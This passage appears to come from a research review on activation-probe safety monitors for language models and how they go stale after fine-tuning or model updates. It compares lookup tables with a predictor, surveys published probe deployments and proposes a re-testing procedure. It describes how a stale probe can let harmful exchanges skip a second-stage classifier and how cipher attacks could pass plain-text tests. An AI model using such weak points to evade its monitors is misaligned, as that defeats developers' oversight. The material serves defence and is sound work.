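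Duan compared the predictor with eight lookup tables, which average the losses of similar probes. The tables ranged from one overall average to a separate average for every combination of update, layer, monitor and model. When a table had no entry for a new case, Duan used a broader average.

Duan tested the predictor on unfamiliar cases by leaving out one group at a time and training on the rest. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

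| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 updates | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One of 6 types of update | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One of 4 monitors | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One of 2 models | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

Duan decided in advance that a lead of at least 0.05 would count as a success. The predictor missed this margin when ranking probes on a new model, where a plain table of past losses did almost as well. This test most closely matches the situation of a developer who has just switched to a new base model, but it used only two models, so the predictor learned from one and predicted the other.

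The results may overstate how well the predictor works on new updates. When Duan left out a LoRA adapter, its merged version stayed in the training data, and the two had almost identical effects. The predictor could link them by the update's purpose, unlike a table that treated them as separate updates.

Most of the predictor's accuracy came from basic facts about the case, namely the model, monitor, update and layer. These inputs alone gave a rank correlation of 0.669, and adding the rest raised it to 0.703. The geometry of the activations contributed most of that gain.

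Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". If developers can re-test only 30% of the probes, Duan reports that using the predictor to choose them catches up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops. The paper doesn't specify whether this is relative to the best lookup table or to random selection. Random selection would catch about 30% of the drops, so if that is the baseline, the predictor would catch up to about 68%. A perfect ranking would catch 98%, because about 30% of all the probes had a large drop.

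The predictor also predicts only losses of AUC, so a probe that it ranks as safe could still produce ten times as many false alarms at its old threshold, as happened in some of Shire and Kim's experiments. Measuring how far the activations have rotated cannot replace a test either, because the angle had no clear relation to the change in AUC on the released models that Tsatsos studied.

### What AI companies have published

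In research at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for information about biological weapons. The probes read activations from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They were experimental, and the researchers say such probes need testing against adaptive attackers before deployment.

They also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier. This classifier depends on the shared layers below it, so updating those layers could make it stale too. They don't discuss refitting or re-testing either kind of classifier for new model versions or customer fine-tunes.

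*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a production-grade system that monitors for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

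A stale probe could weaken both stages of this system. The separate classifier never runs on exchanges that score below the probe's threshold, and the probe contributes more than half of the final score for the rest.

The share of traffic the monitor passes on would at least reveal a general shift in scores. If scores are normally distributed, lowering all of them by half a standard deviation would cut that share from 5.5% to 1.8%. But the share would hardly change if only the scores of harmful exchanges fell.

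Earlier experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, so Anthropic must have either fitted a new probe for Sonnet 4.5 or carried the old one over. The paper doesn't specify which, and it contains no policy on refitting or re-testing probes for each model version or for customer fine-tunes. It does recommend regular red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards, and tests of the whole system.

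Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed. They tested their probes on new kinds of prompt, including long inputs, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, but not on updated models. They don't say whether Google refits or re-tests its probes for each model version or for customer fine-tunes.

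They recommend saving activations to disk, which makes it faster to try new probe designs. But saved activations come from one version of the model, so developers have to recompute them before refitting a probe for the next version. This should take little compute with the 3,175 training examples that Kramár and colleagues used.

The system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models describe other uses of activation monitoring. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cybersecurity part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, probes monitor three categories of cyber use of the model, which only vetted partners can access. Another card has a section on large-scale activation monitoring of reinforcement learning transcripts. Staleness could matter there too, because reinforcement learning changes the model.

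Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but the card's opening description doesn't identify them as activation probes.

Companies may run these tests without publishing the details. A company knows when it is about to release a new version and can plan a re-test. Customer fine-tunes are harder to manage because every customer creates a new version of the model and the company doesn't choose the training data.

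### A re-testing procedure

The evidence supports the following procedure, although some of its steps are only reasonable precautions.

1. Re-test every monitor after fine-tuning, and spot-check it after quantization. Duan's results support this directly, since fine-tuning often caused large drops and quantization rarely did.

2. Check the software before blaming the model. Developers can run the base model through the production system and confirm that the probe reproduces its stored scores, then confirm that the successor uses the same layer, token position and chat template. If quantization has rotated the activations, the probe's weights need the matching rotation. This step is a precaution, but Cunningham and colleagues did find that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through.

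3. If there isn't time to test everything at once, start with the monitors most likely to fail. Duan tested this kind of ranking, but only on two models. For a new model, a table of past losses may be nearly as good. The ranking should decide only the order of the tests, so that no monitor goes untested.

4. Run labelled prompts through the successor and measure the AUC, as well as the recall and false-positive rate at the old threshold. Studies of frozen probes have used all of these measures, and Shire and Kim's results show why AUC alone isn't enough. If the labels describe the model's behaviour, developers have to label the successor's behaviour afresh.

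The test set should cover each kind of prompt separately. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench on the same base models. Using more prompts also makes the measured recall more precise. With 100 harmful prompts, a measured recall of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and with 400 by about 4.

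5. If only the threshold is wrong, reset it on harmless prompts. If the AUC has fallen, refit or realign the probe. Then repeat step 4 on prompts that played no part in the repair. Duan tested refitting and realignment after fine-tuning, while Alpman and Altun tested new thresholds on probes transferred between unrelated models.

6. After release, keep tracking the scores on fixed reference prompts and the share of traffic that the monitor flags. Developers can also send known harmful prompts through the live system at regular intervals. These are sensible precautions, but the studies of frozen probes didn't test them as ways to detect staleness.

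Another possible check, also untested, is to compare the probe with a text classifier that doesn't read the model's activations. If the two disagree more often after an update, the probe may be stale.

7. Run step 4 automatically on each customer's fine-tuned model before it goes into use. This follows from the results on fine-tuning, but it won't catch every problem. After a cipher attack, for example, the monitor might pass every test in plain text while missing harmful requests in code. Fitting the probe on several successors, as Youstra and colleagues did, is a partly tested defence.
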